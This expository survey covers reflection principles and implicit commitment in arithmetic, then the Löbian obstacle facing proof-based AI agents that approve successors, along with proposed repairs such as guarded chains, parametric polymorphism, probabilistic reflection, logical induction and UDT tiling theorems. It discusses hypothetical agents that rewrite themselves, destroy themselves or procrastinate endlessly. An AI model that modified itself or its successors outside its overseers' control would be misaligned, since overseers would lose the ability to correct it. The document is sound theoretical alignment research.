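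This measure is informative only when some stage proves exactly the Π1 sentences that the theory does, which is true of many familiar theories but not all. The measure also depends on a natural notation, and "natural" is no better defined for notations than for theories. Beklemishev has proposed building the notations from the consistency and reflection statements, but Walsh doubts that current results single out Beklemishev's system as the right one.

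### Does accepting PA commit one to its consistency?

Feferman described the theories in a progression as ones "whose acceptability is implicit in acceptance of the starting theory". Philosophers call this view the *implicit commitment thesis*. If it is correct, someone who accepts PA but not its reflection principles is making a mistake.

Walter Dean objected that some views in the foundations of mathematics justify one theory and nothing stronger. He called such theories *epistemically stable*. Two such views are Tait's finitism, which justifies nothing stronger than PRA, and Daniel Isaacson's view that PA has a privileged status among theories of arithmetic. If either view is tenable, one can accept a theory without being committed to anything beyond it.

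*In Defense of the Implicit Commitment Thesis* (Brauer, 2022) argues from mathematical certainty, meaning the absence of mathematical grounds for doubt. If you are certain of the axioms of S but doubt □φ → φ, your doubt requires a plausible scenario in which S proves φ and φ is false. Some axiom of S would be false in that scenario, but you have no mathematical grounds for doubting the axioms. Brauer adds that you must accept the axioms under a description that you recognise as yours, and Tait's finitist has no such description of PRA. He concedes that Isaacson's view refutes the thesis in its most general form, but defends a slightly weaker one.

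The argument is persuasive about real proofs. But if S does not prove φ, there is a nonstandard model in which the axioms of S and □φ are true and φ is false. Ruling out such a model requires already knowing that proofs are finite in the ordinary sense, which the axioms of S cannot express. So the commitment seems to come from S together with an understanding of what a proof is.

A more formal argument derives uniform reflection from two assumptions that look harmless. Łełyk and Nicolai (2023), in *Implicit Commitment in a General Setting*, state them roughly as follows:

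- *Invariance*: if a simple procedure turns proofs in S into proofs in S′ of the same sentences, and a weak theory verifies this, then the commitments of S are among those of S′.
- *Reflection*: if a weak theory proves that φ(0), φ(1), φ(2) and so on are all axioms of S, then ∀x φ(x) is among the commitments of S.

Let S′ be S plus the axiom "if n codes a proof of φ(m) in S, then φ(m)" for each pair of numbers n and m. S already proves these axioms, which are instances of explicit reflection, so by Invariance S′ has no commitments that S lacks. By Reflection, S′ is committed to the generalisation over all n and m, which is uniform reflection for φ, so S is committed to it too.

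Neither Invariance nor Reflection goes beyond S on its own, at least for theories with ordinary axiom schemes, but someone who sympathizes with Dean can still reject the combination. Invariance lets one take infinitely many theorems as axioms, and under Reflection they then count as accepted all at once. Tait's finitist accepts each theorem separately but denies that this amounts to accepting the general claim. The derivation is valuable because it narrows the dispute to that step.

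Leon Horsten holds instead that people who know a theory can come to know that it is consistent without proving it, because using the theory at all presupposes its consistency. Halbach (2026), in *Incompleteness, Reflection, and Implicit Commitment*, calls this a "sleight of hand". He thinks that people who accept reflection principles have tacitly adopted a theory of truth, used it to piece together a soundness proof, and forgotten the additional assumptions. He concludes that implicit commitment is "a delusion".

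Halbach also raises the new objection that reflection can lead from a reasonable theory to a contradiction. His main example keeps the Friedman–Sheard truth axioms for "not", "and" and "for all" but drops that theory's two rules. The resulting theory is conservative over PA and has a model with only the ordinary numbers. If we repeatedly add the statement that everything the current theory proves is true, the result after ω steps is ω-inconsistent, for the same reason as the full Friedman–Sheard theory, and one more step makes it inconsistent. Another example has infinitely many truth predicates, each applying only to sentences that contain later ones. It proves no false arithmetical sentences, but adding uniform reflection makes it inconsistent.

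Halbach admits that one could call these theories unreasonable, and he is still looking for a natural theory that becomes inconsistent only after many rounds of local or uniform reflection. His examples also depend on axioms about truth, which PA does not have. If PA is sound, so is every stage reached by iterating reflection along a genuine well-ordering. But anyone who gives this as a reason to accept the reflection principles for PA assumes that PA is sound, which is what those principles were meant to express.

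## Why can't a proof-based agent approve an equal successor?

People who trust PA can act on its theorems without stating that trust as an axiom, but a program that acts only on what it can prove needs a proof that the trust is justified. In 2013, MIRI co-founder Eliezer Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff worked out what this means for a program deciding whether to build another like itself.

### From proofs of safety to safety

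Yudkowsky and Herreshoff's agent has a goal and a theory T. It takes an action only after finding a proof in T that the action is safe, which here means that the action either achieves the goal or changes nothing that matters. One possible action is to write and run another agent. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff wanted a design whose agents would approve successors of the same design, which would approve successors of their own, and so on. They called this property *tiling*.

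Let P be the parent and S a successor with the same theory and rule. Safe(a) is the sentence that action a is safe, and b is the action of building S. Suppose building S can do harm only through what S does afterwards.

1. By reading S's code, P proves that for every action a, if S takes a, then □Safe(a).
2. To prove Safe(b), P has to prove that for every a, if S takes a, then Safe(a).
3. The missing link is ∀a (□Safe(a) → Safe(a)), which is uniform reflection for "a is safe".
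4. T proves that if □∀a Safe(a), then □Safe(a) for each a. If T also proved line 3, it would prove □∀a Safe(a) → ∀a Safe(a).
5. By Löb's theorem, T would then prove ∀a Safe(a).

So P can approve S by this argument only if T proves that every action is safe, and in that case neither agent needs a safety rule. This is the Löbian obstacle. It also arises if S uses a theory stronger than T, because trusting the stronger theory includes trusting T.

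The argument also applies when S is the agent's own future self. An agent that leaves its code unchanged cannot prove that tomorrow's version will act safely. According to the MIRI workshop report *Vingean Reflection*, most logical agents with a strict safety requirement would therefore want to destroy themselves.

Comparing actions instead of certifying them as safe doesn't help. Fallenstein and Soares (2014), in *Problems of self-reference in self-improving space-time embedded intelligence*, describe an agent with a fallback action, such as doing nothing, and an untrusted program that suggests alternatives. Each suggestion comes with a proof that its expected utility is at least that of the fallback. The agent checks the proof and takes the fallback if the proof is invalid. To approve a successor like itself, the agent needs reflection for the statement "this action is at least as good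 as the successor's fallback". By Löb's theorem, it would then prove that every action is at least as good as the successor's fallback, so that fallback would be the worst of all possible policies.

Jürgen Schmidhuber's *Gödel machine* is a design for a program that rewrites itself once it proves that a rewrite is better than carrying on unchanged. It has the same problem and one more. The machine can't prove that its own theory is consistent. If the theory is inconsistent, a later version of the machine could find a "proof" in favour of any action, and might happen to find one for the best action. The machine can't rule this out, so it can't prove that any rewrite is strictly better than carrying on.

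### Why the parent cannot check the proofs itself

T does prove explicit reflection, so if P knew which proofs S would find, it could verify them one at a time and approve S without trusting T in general.

But the usual reason to build a successor is that it will think of things its parent has not. If an agent could predict its smarter successors' actions in detail, it would already be as smart as they are. In a 2015 report summarised in MIRI's *New report*, Fallenstein and Soares call this the *Vingean principle*, after the science fiction writer Vernor Vinge. The parent therefore has to reason about the successor's actions collectively, as in line 1 of the derivation, and it needs the general form of reflection to get from line 1 to line 2.

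The usual theory of rational choice avoids the problem by leaving out the principle. In backward induction, for example, an agent works out what it would do in every later situation before making its first choice. Fallenstein and Soares concede that real agents are unlikely to act entirely on formal proofs. They study such agents because they know of no better formal model of reasoning about a successor in general terms.

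### Successors that run out of trust

A theory can prove reflection for a weaker theory, so the parent can build a successor that uses a weaker theory than its own. Let T₀ be ZFC, and let each Tₙ₊₁ be Tₙ together with uniform reflection for Tₙ. An agent that uses T₇ can approve one that uses T₆, which can approve one that uses T₅. After seven rewrites, the successor uses T₀, and the process can't continue in this way.

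Starting from an infinite stage only postpones the problem. An agent that uses T_ω has to give its successor some Tₙ with finite n, and a descending sequence of ordinals always ends after finitely many steps, whatever ordinal it starts from. Each generation can also prove less mathematics than its parent. For example, if the sequence starts from PA instead of ZFC, an agent that uses T₁ can prove Goodstein's theorem, but its successor, which uses T₀, cannot.

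### An endless chain

The alternative is to number the theories upwards, so that each Tₙ trusts Tₙ₊₁. The plain version of this fails because PA can prove that each theory in the chain proves the consistency of the next, and Friedman, Smoryński and Solovay showed that the theories in a computable chain of this kind cannot all be consistent.

Herreshoff's version puts a guard on the trust. Tₙ consists of PA and, for every formula φ, the axiom

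if n does not code a proof of a contradiction in ZF, then ∀x (□ₙ₊₁φ(x) → φ(x)),

where □ₙ₊₁ means provability in Tₙ₊₁. If ZF is consistent, Tₙ can confirm by calculation that n codes no contradiction, so an agent that uses Tₙ trusts one that uses Tₙ₊₁. PA cannot prove that the trust continues through the whole chain, because that would require checking the guard for every n at once, which amounts to Con(ZF). This is essentially Visser's descending sequence. It is consistent because a false theorem of T₀ would depend on a false theorem of T₁, and so on along the chain, so every guard would be true and ZF would be consistent. PA with a truth predicate can carry out this reasoning, so if T₀ were inconsistent, that theory would prove Con(ZF), which it is too weak to do if ZF is consistent.

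With this chain, agents can keep approving successors forever, and each trusts at least PA. The drawback, as with Visser's sequence, is that T₀ proves ZF inconsistent. An agent that used T₀ would be willing to approve a plan that works only after somebody finds a contradiction in ZF.

### The procrastination paradox

The guarded chain also has a more practical problem, which Yudkowsky named the *procrastination paradox* in 2013. Suppose an agent wants a button pressed and does not care when. At each step it can press the button or wait, and waiting leaves it in exactly the same situation at the next step. It reasons that if it waits now, then at the next step it will either press the button or have found a proof that waiting again is fine because the button will still get pressed. Either way the button gets pressed, so it is fine to wait. The agent reasons the same way at every step and never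 presses the button.

The reasoning requires only that the agent trust its later self enough to accept that self's conclusions, and it uses no special features of formal proof. Fallenstein and Soares point out that the Löbian obstacle protects an agent from the paradox. If the agent and its later versions all use ZFC, the agent cannot prove that waiting is fine, so it presses the button. *A simple model of the Löbstacle* describes the resulting dilemma, in which the strongest repairs lead to inconsistency and weaker ones can lead to endless delay.

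In a computable world, "the agent eventually presses the button" is a Σ1 sentence, and a sound theory can't prove it if the agent never presses the button. An agent caught in the paradox waits forever because it keeps proving this sentence, so its theory must be unsound. The theories in the guarded chain are unsound in this way, and *Vingean Reflection* confirms that agents based on the chain procrastinate.

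Fallenstein found an endless chain whose theories are all sound. Each theory proves the next one sound only for Π1 sentences. Hilbert's argument about Fermat's theorem shows that the next theory's consistency is enough for this, and there are computable chains of sound theories in which each proves the next one consistent. Many safety properties are Π1, such as "at no time does the agent destroy the world", but "someone will eventually press a button" is not.

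Goals can meet this restriction if rewards shrink over time. Suppose that pressing the button earns 1 now, 1/2 at the next step, 1/4 at the one after, and so on. We can calculate an upper limit on what a policy earns by following it for some number of steps and assuming the maximum reward at every step after that. If an agent has not pressed the button in the first two steps, it can earn at most 1/4 + 1/8 + …, which is 1/2. Two steps of calculation therefore refute the claim that never pressing is as good as pressing at once. In general, the claim that one policy is at least as good as another can be restated as the claim that no such calculation refutes it, which is a Π1 sentence if the rewards are computable.

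### A counter of unknown size

Yudkowsky and Herreshoff's other repair, *parametric polymorphism*, keeps a single theory throughout. It adds to PA a new symbol κ, which stands for some natural number, and for every formula φ the axiom

κ > 0 → (□φ(κ) → φ(κ − 1)),

where □ means provability in this same theory. If the theory proves something about κ, it may conclude that the same holds with κ reduced by one, provided that κ was not already 0. The theory does not determine which number κ is, and this is what makes it consistent:

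1. If κ is 0, the new axioms are true because their if-clauses are false.
2. Suppose that all the axioms are true when κ is n. Then every theorem φ(κ) is true when κ is n, so φ(n) holds.
3. When κ is n + 1, the new axioms assert only that φ(n) holds whenever φ(κ) is a theorem, which line 2 has established. All the axioms are therefore true for n + 1 as well.

By induction, every theorem holds for every number κ. Löb's theorem causes no problem because the theory cannot prove κ > 0. If it could, it would prove its own consistency.

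An agent that uses this theory takes an action only if it can prove that things will remain safe for the next κ steps. Its successor, acting one step later, follows the same rule. From the successor's proof, the parent can conclude only that things remain safe for κ − 1 steps after the successor acts. Adding the parent's own step gives the required κ steps. If κ is 0, there are no later steps to consider. Since κ can be any number, people reasoning outside the theory can conclude that the whole line of agents is safe for as long as it runs.

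The same counter prevents procrastination. Suppose the goal is to press the button within κ steps. To wait, an agent would have to prove that waiting is compatible with the goal even when κ is 0. That is false, so the agent presses the button.

The theory is odd because κ corresponds to nothing in the agent's world. It is hard to explain what a rational agent would believe by accepting these axioms, other than that its trust will last for an unknown time.

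### An implementation in a proof assistant

*Proof-producing reflection for HOL* (Fallenstein and Kumar, 2015) implements a related idea in HOL4, a proof assistant for higher-order logic (HOL). Kumar and colleagues had already defined HOL's proofs and models inside HOL itself and proved there that HOL is sound, meaning that a provable formula is true in every model. To get from "φ is provable" to φ, one also needs a model in which the symbols of φ mean the same as they do outside the model. Fallenstein and Kumar wrote a program that constructs such a model and proves that the meanings match.

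By Gödel's second theorem, this requires an extra assumption, in this case about infinite sets. A *strongly inaccessible cardinal* is an uncountable size that can't be reached from smaller sizes by taking the set of all subsets, or by joining fewer than that many smaller sets. If there is one above the size of HOL's basic infinite type, HOL has a suitable model. A proof inside the model can't use the same assumption, so assuming one such cardinal justifies trust only in proofs that assume none, and assuming t + 1 of them justifies trust in proofs that assume t.

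Fallenstein and Kumar's example is an operating system that must never overwrite a certain file but can replace itself with a new version. Let Safe(t, v) mean that version v, together with any versions it permits, behaves safely for t updates. The system installs v only if it receives a proof that, for every t, the existence of t cardinals implies Safe(t, v).

1. Assume t + 1 cardinals. Reflection then turns any proof that the system accepts into the conclusion Safe(t, v).
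2. So every version that the initial system v₀ can install is safe for t updates.
3. If v₀ itself behaves safely until its first update, it is safe for t + 1 updates.
4. Hence t + 1 cardinals imply Safe(t + 1, v₀), which has the same form as the statement required of v.

Line 3 restores the cardinal lost in line 1, so later versions can use the same argument for their own updates, even if they change the update mechanism. Someone who relies on the initial system has to accept that there are t such cardinals for every t. One can construct a model where this holds if there is a *Mahlo cardinal*, a much larger infinity whose existence set theorists often assume but cannot prove in ZFC.

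MIRI's *New paper* (2015) adds that Fallenstein and Kumar derived the model of set theory from a simpler axiom than Kumar had used before. The automation takes about 1,800 lines of code and 1,000 lines of proof script. It shows that the reflective step works in a real proof assistant, but Fallenstein and Kumar left its use in a self-modifying system to future work.

Software can also replace part of itself without having to prove that either the old or the new version is sound. The existing theorem prover Milawa lets users replace its whole proof checker if they first prove that the new checker accepts only sentences that the old one could already prove. Anyone who trusted the old checker can then trust the new one. The new checker can be faster, but it can't prove anything the old one couldn't.

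### Copies and notebooks

| Design | Unlimited successors | Avoids procrastination | Trusts an exact copy |
|---|---|---|---|
| T₇, T₆, … | no | yes | no |
| guarded chain | yes | no | no |
| chain of sound theories | yes | yes | no |
| unknown counter κ | yes | yes | only about later decisions |

No repair gives an agent full trust in its own present reasoning (see the last column of the table). Agents in a chain have to switch to the next theory at every step, so they would want to rewrite themselves each time they examined their own code. Yudkowsky objected that the counter does not really avoid this, since the agent is still rewritten as time passes.

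*Vingean Reflection* illustrates the gap with two problems. In the first, an agent faces a hard decision and sees a copy of itself choose action a in the same situation. It knows that the copy acts only on proofs of safety, and it could save time by also choosing a, but none of these designs allows it to. In the second, an agent proves a difficult theorem φ, writes it in a notebook and finds it there a week later. The agent can infer that it once proved φ, and therefore □φ, but it can't infer φ from this.

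It is debatable whether an agent should imitate its copy. One commenter on the workshop report imagined someone correctly telling the agent that it is about to take action a. If the agent could infer from this that a is safe, it would take a without anyone having checked it, and a could be any action. The problem was therefore restricted to copies that have checked the action themselves.

### Weaver's assertibility

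The mathematician Nik Weaver responded to the obstacle in 2013 by replacing provability with *assertibility*. Weaver's theories extend PA with a predicate for sentences that one may assert. They don't assume that every sentence either is or is not assertible, because of sentences like W, "this sentence is not assertible". If W held, it would be assertible, which contradicts what it says, so W is false. The law of excluded middle would then imply that W is assertible even though it is false. In Weaver's logic, one can prove only that if W were assertible, a contradiction would be assertible too.

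Weaver proved that any such theory whose arithmetical theorems are true "effectively verifies its own soundness". But it can't do so by proving "if φ is assertible, then φ" for every φ, because assertibility satisfies the three derivability conditions and Löb's argument applies to any predicate that does. An agent therefore needs permission to act on a claim's assertibility without first deriving the claim.

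Weaver proposed a rule of this kind for the notebook problem. The agent may act on □φ, □□φ and so on as if they were φ, though it does not infer φ from them. This solves the notebook problem, because reading a theorem in the notebook only adds a box. The rule does not remove the original obstacle, because P can prove that S will have a proof of safety with some number of boxes, but not what the number is. To remove an unspecified number of boxes, P would need reflection.

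A more permissive rule would define an action as acceptable if it is safe or provably acceptable. The agent can then prove from this definition that any provably acceptable action is acceptable. By Löb's theorem, it can therefore prove that every action is acceptable, including harmful ones.

### Is the definition of trust at fault?

In an exchange on the web forum LessWrong, Morgan Rogers accepted all the mathematics but denied that it creates an obstacle. Under the definition of trust used in the derivation, an agent trusts another only if it can prove that the other's reasoning is sound. No consistent agent trusts itself in this sense, so Rogers concluded that the definition is bad. An agent uses its own theorems without proving that its logic is sound, and Rogers argued that it can use another agent's theorems in the same way. It needs only a built-in assumption that proofs in that logic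 are reliable, which it applies without stating it.

Abram Demski, a researcher at MIRI, replied that trust has to mean being willing to delegate an important task. If P may act only on proofs in T, it still cannot prove in T that delegating to S is safe. If P uses a stronger logic to make the decision while S is confined to T, then S is weaker than P, and each successor is again weaker than the one before. Rogers answered that trusting another agent's proofs is different from trusting it to act on them, and claimed to have settled only the first. Demski later conceded having been too stubborn about the definition of trust.

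Rogers is right that P can use any proof S hands over, just as a mathematician can use a colleague's. But P has to decide whether to build S before S has proved anything, and a new definition of trust does not supply the missing proof of Safe(b). The designers would have to change P's rule, for example by letting P build, without a proof, any agent with the same theory and rule. Fallenstein and Kumar consider a similar restriction for their operating system, which would reject any new version that changes the update mechanism. The designers would then have to justify their trust in the logic only once, but the successors could never improve their logic or proof checker. An agent with the button goal would also be free to wait forever, since waiting only hands the task to an identical agent.

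### Do selector proofs remove the obstacle?

Artemov concludes in *Provability of Consistency* that selector proofs remove a supposed logical barrier to self-verifying AI. Formal systems can verify "their actual derivations", Artemov argues, so safe AI becomes a matter of engineering and alignment. The survey does not discuss agents that build successors, but the claim is easy to test on P and S. Let both use PA, and take the series of sentences

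Proof(n, ⌜Safe(a)⌝) → Safe(a)

for all numbers n and actions a. PA has a selector proof of this series, which covers every proof S could ever find, including those that P has not seen. From it, P can infer that whatever proof S finds, PA proves the corresponding instance, and so PA proves that S's action is safe. That is □Safe(a), which P already knew from S's code. To drop the box, P would again need reflection.

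The failure is general because selector proofs add no theorems to PA, as Artemov proves. "Building S is safe" is a single sentence, so if PA does not prove it, selector proofs do not help.

A different rule would let P build a successor whenever there is a selector proof of the series for that successor's theory. This rule is too lenient with equal successors, because for them the series has a selector proof in any theory with the required arithmetic. An agent that used PA + ¬Con(PA), and so believed PA inconsistent, would approve a successor with the same false belief. The rule is also too strict with improved successors. For a successor that uses PA + Con(PA), replacing Safe(a) with 0 = 1 gives a series that amounts to the consistency of PA + Con(PA), and PA has no selector proof of that.

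Artemov's claim holds for proofs that somebody examines. The parent P could keep running and check each of S's proofs before S acts. Explicit reflection is enough for this, and checking the proofs would usually take far less work than finding them. But P must first decide to keep running as the checker. Its later self is then an agent with the same theory and the same rule, and P cannot prove that this agent will act safely either.

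## Does probabilistic reasoning remove the obstacle?

The agents discussed so far act only on proofs. People seldom have proof that their colleagues are reliable, and they delegate work when they think it will probably turn out well. An agent that reasoned this way would need to assign probabilities to statements about probabilities, including its own, and such statements could bring back the liar paradox.

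### Probabilities instead of truth values

In 2013 Paul Christiano, Yudkowsky, Herreshoff and Mihaly Barasz proved that a theory can describe its own probabilities almost perfectly. *Early draft of naturalistic reflection paper* (MIRI, 2013) called the result a "loophole" in Tarski's theorem that arithmetic cannot define its own truth.

Let Pr assign a number to every sentence. As *Walkthrough of “Definability of Truth in Probabilistic Logic”* explains, Pr is *coherent* if one can divide a total weight of 1 among the possible models so that Pr(φ) is always the weight of the models in which φ is true. Now add a symbol for Pr to the language. Ideally, Pr would be certain of exactly the true statements about its own values:

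a < Pr(φ) < b if and only if Pr(a < Pr(⌜φ⌝) < b) = 1.

A liar sentence rules this out. Let G be equivalent to "Pr(⌜G⌝) < 1". Then Pr(G) < 1 if and only if Pr(G) = 1, which is impossible. Christiano and his co-workers therefore kept only one direction, their *reflection principle*:

if a < Pr(φ) < b, then Pr(a < Pr(⌜φ⌝) < b) = 1, for all rational numbers a and b.

With this principle, Pr can be certain that each of its own values lies within an arbitrarily small interval, but it need not be certain of the exact value. Suppose a sentence means "my probability is below 0.3". If its probability were above 0.3, Pr would be certain that the sentence is false and would assign it probability 0. If its probability were below 0.3, Pr would be certain that the sentence is true and would assign it probability 1. Both cases are contradictions, so the probability is exactly 0.3. Pr is certain that the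 value lies between 0.299 and 0.301, and assigns a 30 per cent probability to the value being slightly below 0.3.

The proof that such a Pr exists uses a fixed point:

1. Let A be the set of coherent assignments that give every axiom of the theory probability 1. Any mixture of two members of A is also in A, and so is any limit of members.
2. For each Pr in A, collect all the true statements of the form a < Pr(φ) < b. Let f(Pr) be the set of assignments in A that are certain of all of them.
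3. If Pr(φ) lies strictly between a and b, so does the value of φ under any assignment close enough to Pr. This makes f well behaved under limits.
4. Kakutani's fixed-point theorem then gives a Pr that belongs to its own f(Pr), and this Pr satisfies the reflection principle.

The proof gives no way to compute Pr, and Pr assigns probability zero to the standard model of arithmetic. To see why, take G again, the sentence equivalent to "Pr(⌜G⌝) < 1". Pr(G) must be 1, so by the reflection principle Pr assigns probability 1 to the statement that Pr(G) is below 1 and, for each n, to the statement that Pr(G) is above 1 − 1/n. Because coherent probabilities are countably additive, Pr also assigns probability 1 to all these statements holding together. The gap between Pr(G) and 1 would then be positive but smaller than 1/n for every ordinary n, which is possible only in nonstandard models. *Reflective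 probability distributions and standard models of arithmetic* credits this result to Fallenstein and shows that the cause is countable additivity. A measure that is only finitely additive can satisfy a version of the reflection principle on standard models alone. Giving the standard model probability zero is worrying for an agent whose goal is that someone eventually presses a button, because in a nonstandard model the press may come after every ordinary step.

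Pr also cannot assign probability 1 to the reflection principle as a general statement. If it did, and if it also assigned probability 1 to its own coherence, it would assign probability 1 to the statement that Pr(⌜G⌝) < 1 implies Pr(⌜G⌝) = 1. It would then assign probability 1 to the negation of G, although Pr(G) = 1.

### Where Löb's argument fails

*Understanding Trust* (Demski, Hsia and Rapoport, 2025) credits Stuart Armstrong with observing in 2013 that Löb's theorem fails for probabilistic reasoning. The problem is with D3, the condition □φ → □□φ. When □ means "has probability at least 0.91", the system may not be certain that a sentence with probability exactly 0.91 has probability at least 0.91. It can be nearly certain only of a slightly weaker claim, such as that the probability is at least 0.9.

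Suppose a system proves that φ is true if φ has probability at least 0.8. Let L be equivalent to "if L has probability at least 0.9, then φ", and follow Löb's proof:

1. Suppose that L has probability at least 0.91.
2. By the weakened D3, the system is nearly certain that L has probability at least 0.9.
3. L and the statement in line 2 together imply φ, so φ has probability of about 0.91 or more.
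4. By the assumption about φ, φ is true.

The system has now proved "if L has probability at least 0.91, then φ". The next step in Löb's proof would be to conclude L, but L is the same statement with 0.9 in place of 0.91. If the probability of L lies between 0.9 and 0.91, the proved statement does not imply φ. One can make the gap between the two thresholds as narrow as one likes but cannot close it.

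The theorem itself fails, as well as this proof of it. Suppose the system proves that the probabilities of a sentence and its negation add up to 1. Since it proves 0 ≠ 1, it can prove that 0 = 1 has probability below 0.9. This refutes the if-clause of "if 0 = 1 has probability at least 0.9, then 0 = 1", so the system proves that conditional, but it does not prove 0 = 1. In PA the corresponding if-clause is □(0 = 1), which PA cannot refute if it is consistent.

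Armstrong's observation removes the argument that self-trust is impossible, but it does not give an agent a way to trust a successor, or probabilities that the agent could calculate. Jessica Taylor, Christiano and Fallenstein developed *reflective oracles*, which let an agent that uses probabilities have hypotheses about agents like itself. *Seeking Collaborators*, Demski's description of a research project, objects that these require a kind of "prophecy", in which a computation can look ahead to the output of any computation, including itself. An agent can easily trust a successor if it can foresee everything the successor will do, but the Vingean principle excludes that case.

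### Prices for sentences

*Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen et al., 2016) gives a computable way to assign probabilities to sentences before anyone has proved or refuted them. It treats each sentence φ as a share that pays $1 if φ is true and nothing otherwise. On each day n, a *logical inductor* sets a price for every sentence, and that price is its probability that the sentence is true. Meanwhile, a theorem prover gradually lists the theorems of some theory, such as PA.

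*Traders* are programs that decide what to buy and sell at these prices, using computing time polynomial in n. A trader's holdings have a value under each assignment of truth values that is consistent, by propositional logic, with the theorems listed so far. A trader *exploits* the market if, over time, these possible values are bounded below but not above. A logical inductor is any sequence of prices that no such trader exploits. *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* (2017) adds that the restriction to polynomial time is not crucial to the definition.

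A trader can profit without knowing which sentences are true. If φ and ¬φ each cost 30 cents, buying both costs 60 cents and brings in $1. An inductor has to eliminate persistent opportunities like this, so its prices come to follow logical patterns, often long before the theorem prover reaches those sentences. If no efficient method predicts the digits of π, the price of "the nth digit of π is 7" approaches 10 cents. Levine suggests that programs in a Prisoner's Dilemma could use such prices to estimate the chance that an opponent will cooperate while still searching for a proof themselves.

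The algorithm simulates a growing collection of traders with limited budgets. Each day it sets prices at which their combined trades can gain almost nothing. Brouwer's fixed-point theorem guarantees that such prices exist if each trader's orders change continuously with the prices. Without continuity, the sentence "my price today is below 50 cents" would have no stable price, since a trader could buy it whenever it cost less than 50 cents and sell it otherwise. The continuity requirement rules out such a trader. The sentence's price then approaches 50 cents, and no efficient trader can reliably tell whether it is above or below 50 cents.

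Garrabrant and colleagues applied this to the question Hilbert wanted to settle. Let f be any computable function, however fast it grows. If PA is consistent, an inductor for PA sets a price approaching $1, as n grows, for the sentence "no proof of a contradiction in PA has f(n) or fewer symbols". If ZFC is consistent, the inductor's price for the matching sentence about ZFC also approaches $1. A program that assumed every theory consistent until it saw a contradiction could do this too. But if a program can efficiently list a sequence of inconsistent theories, an inductor also learns to set low prices on claims that they are consistent, even when their shortest contradictions are very long.

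The price of Con(PA) itself converges to something strictly between $0 and $1. If it fell towards $0, a trader could buy one share for at most 50 cents, another for at most 25 cents, and so on, spending no more than $1 in all. PA never refutes Con(PA), so every share might still pay $1, and the trader's possible gain would grow without limit. The same strategy applied to ¬Con(PA) stops the price of Con(PA) from approaching $1. The theorem prover never provides evidence against nonstandard numbers, so the inductor never rules out a nonstandard proof of 0 = 1.

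### Self-trust and its limits

Inductors satisfy a probabilistic counterpart of reflection. In rough form, the self-trust theorem states that

Pr_now(φ | Pr_later(φ) > p) ≳ p,

where the sign ≳ allows an error that shrinks to zero over time. If an inductor learns that it will later give φ a probability above 95 per cent, it should already give φ about 95 per cent or more on that condition. It need not calculate the later price first, so this kind of trust fits the Vingean principle.

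The statement would be false with a sharp cut-off at p. Let φ say "my price on that later day will be below 50 cents". If the later price is 50 cents or more, φ is false, however high that price is. The precise theorem therefore replaces the condition "above p" with a quantity that rises continuously from 0 to 1 near p. This lets an inductor trust its future prices in general and still recognise that they will be wrong about paradoxical sentences like φ.

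Garrabrant and colleagues warn that their algorithm does not make decisions. An agent needs to compare the outcomes of several actions, but once it can work out which one it will take, "I take another action" contradicts what it knows. The algorithm's conditional probabilities are not guaranteed to be sensible in such cases. Its guarantees also concern long sequences of sentences, and no algorithm can calculate how long the errors take to become small. An agent deciding today whether to build a particular successor therefore cannot rely on the self-trust theorem for that decision. According to *Seeking Collaborators*, Sam Eisenstat has obtained a limited tiling result for a decision theory based on logical induction.

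### Trust as leaving a decision alone

Demski and colleagues first set logical uncertainty aside and asked when an agent that maximises expected utility would want to modify itself. They say that an agent making one decision trusts another decision if, given the chance, it would not prefer to change how the other is made. The other decision may be the agent's own at a different time or another agent's. Whether the agent trusts it depends on which modifications are available.

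They use *updateless decision theory* (UDT), which Wei Dai proposed in 2009. It evaluates actions by the agent's prior, the beliefs it had before making any observations. Suppose a perfect predictor flips a fair coin. If it lands heads, the predictor asks the agent for $10. If it lands tails, the predictor gives the agent $100, but only if the agent would have paid after heads. An agent that updates its beliefs after seeing heads will refuse, since paying now only loses money. But before the flip, a policy of paying was worth $45 on average, so this agent would have wanted to rewrite itself to pay. A UDT agent doesn't need to rewrite itself, because it still evaluates paying by its prior and so pays after heads.

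Dai described two versions. UDT 1.0 considers one observation at a time and picks the best response to it. UDT 1.1 chooses the best complete policy, which assigns a response to every possible observation.

UDT 1.0 and UDT 1.1 can differ when someone asks an agent twice to press a red or a green button. The person tells the agent which turn it is and erases its memory of the first choice before the second. The agent gets $10 for pressing green both times, $5 for pressing red both times, and otherwise nothing. UDT 1.1 chooses green for both turns. Suppose a UDT 1.0 agent thinks there is only a 20 per cent chance that it presses green on the other turn. Pressing green now is then worth $2 on average and pressing red $4, so it presses red, and may do so both times. If it could press green and also rewire itself to press green on the other turn, it would expect $10 and take that option, so UDT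 1.0 does not tile in this case.

### The tiling theorems

All four theorems conclude that the agent does not strictly prefer to modify itself. The first is for UDT 1.1 and assumes *Policy Fairness*, the condition that two policies are equally good if they lead to the same outward behaviour. Every policy with self-modifications has a counterpart that behaves identically without them, so the agent gains nothing by modifying itself. Demski and colleagues find this unsatisfying because one large calculation settles every decision in advance, so no part of the agent has to trust another part whose choices it cannot foresee.

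The second theorem is for UDT 1.0 and adds the assumption of *Policy Coordination*, which means that if some policy is at least as good overall as the agent's own, each of its individual actions must also look at least as good as the agent's own action. The button case violates this because choosing green both times is the better policy, but green looks worse on each turn. Under this assumption, the agent always has an ordinary action that looks at least as good as the modification, because it can follow the policy that behaves like its own without modifying anything. But as Demski and colleagues admit, the agent trusts itself because of a "bold and unjustifiable assumption" that it believes its own decisions are good.

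Their third theorem lets a UDT 1.0 agent reason about how it makes decisions. It has five assumptions:

| Assumption | What it requires |
|---|---|
| Limited Self-Modification | a modification fixes exactly one other decision and cannot force further modifications |
| Fine-Grained Fairness | modifying a decision is worth as much as pretending to, given that the decision would have come out that way anyway |
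| Faith in Joint Argmax | "I will do my part of the best pair of actions", without naming the action, promises at least as much as the best pair itself |
| Action Coordination | the agent is certain that the action that looks best at the other decision is also part of the best pair |
| Knowledge of Decision Procedure | the agent is certain that it will choose whatever looks best at each decision |

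Suppose that a self-modification forces some action at another decision.

1. By Fine-Grained Fairness, it is worth as much as an ordinary action now together with the forced action there.
2. This is at most the value of the best pair: the best ordinary action now with the best action there.
3. By Faith in Joint Argmax, the agent expects at least as much from its best ordinary action now if it knows only that it will do its part of the best pair there.
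4. By Action Coordination, that part is simply whatever looks best there.
5. By Knowledge of Decision Procedure, the agent is already certain that it will do this, so the condition adds nothing.
6. The modification is therefore worth no more than the best ordinary action.

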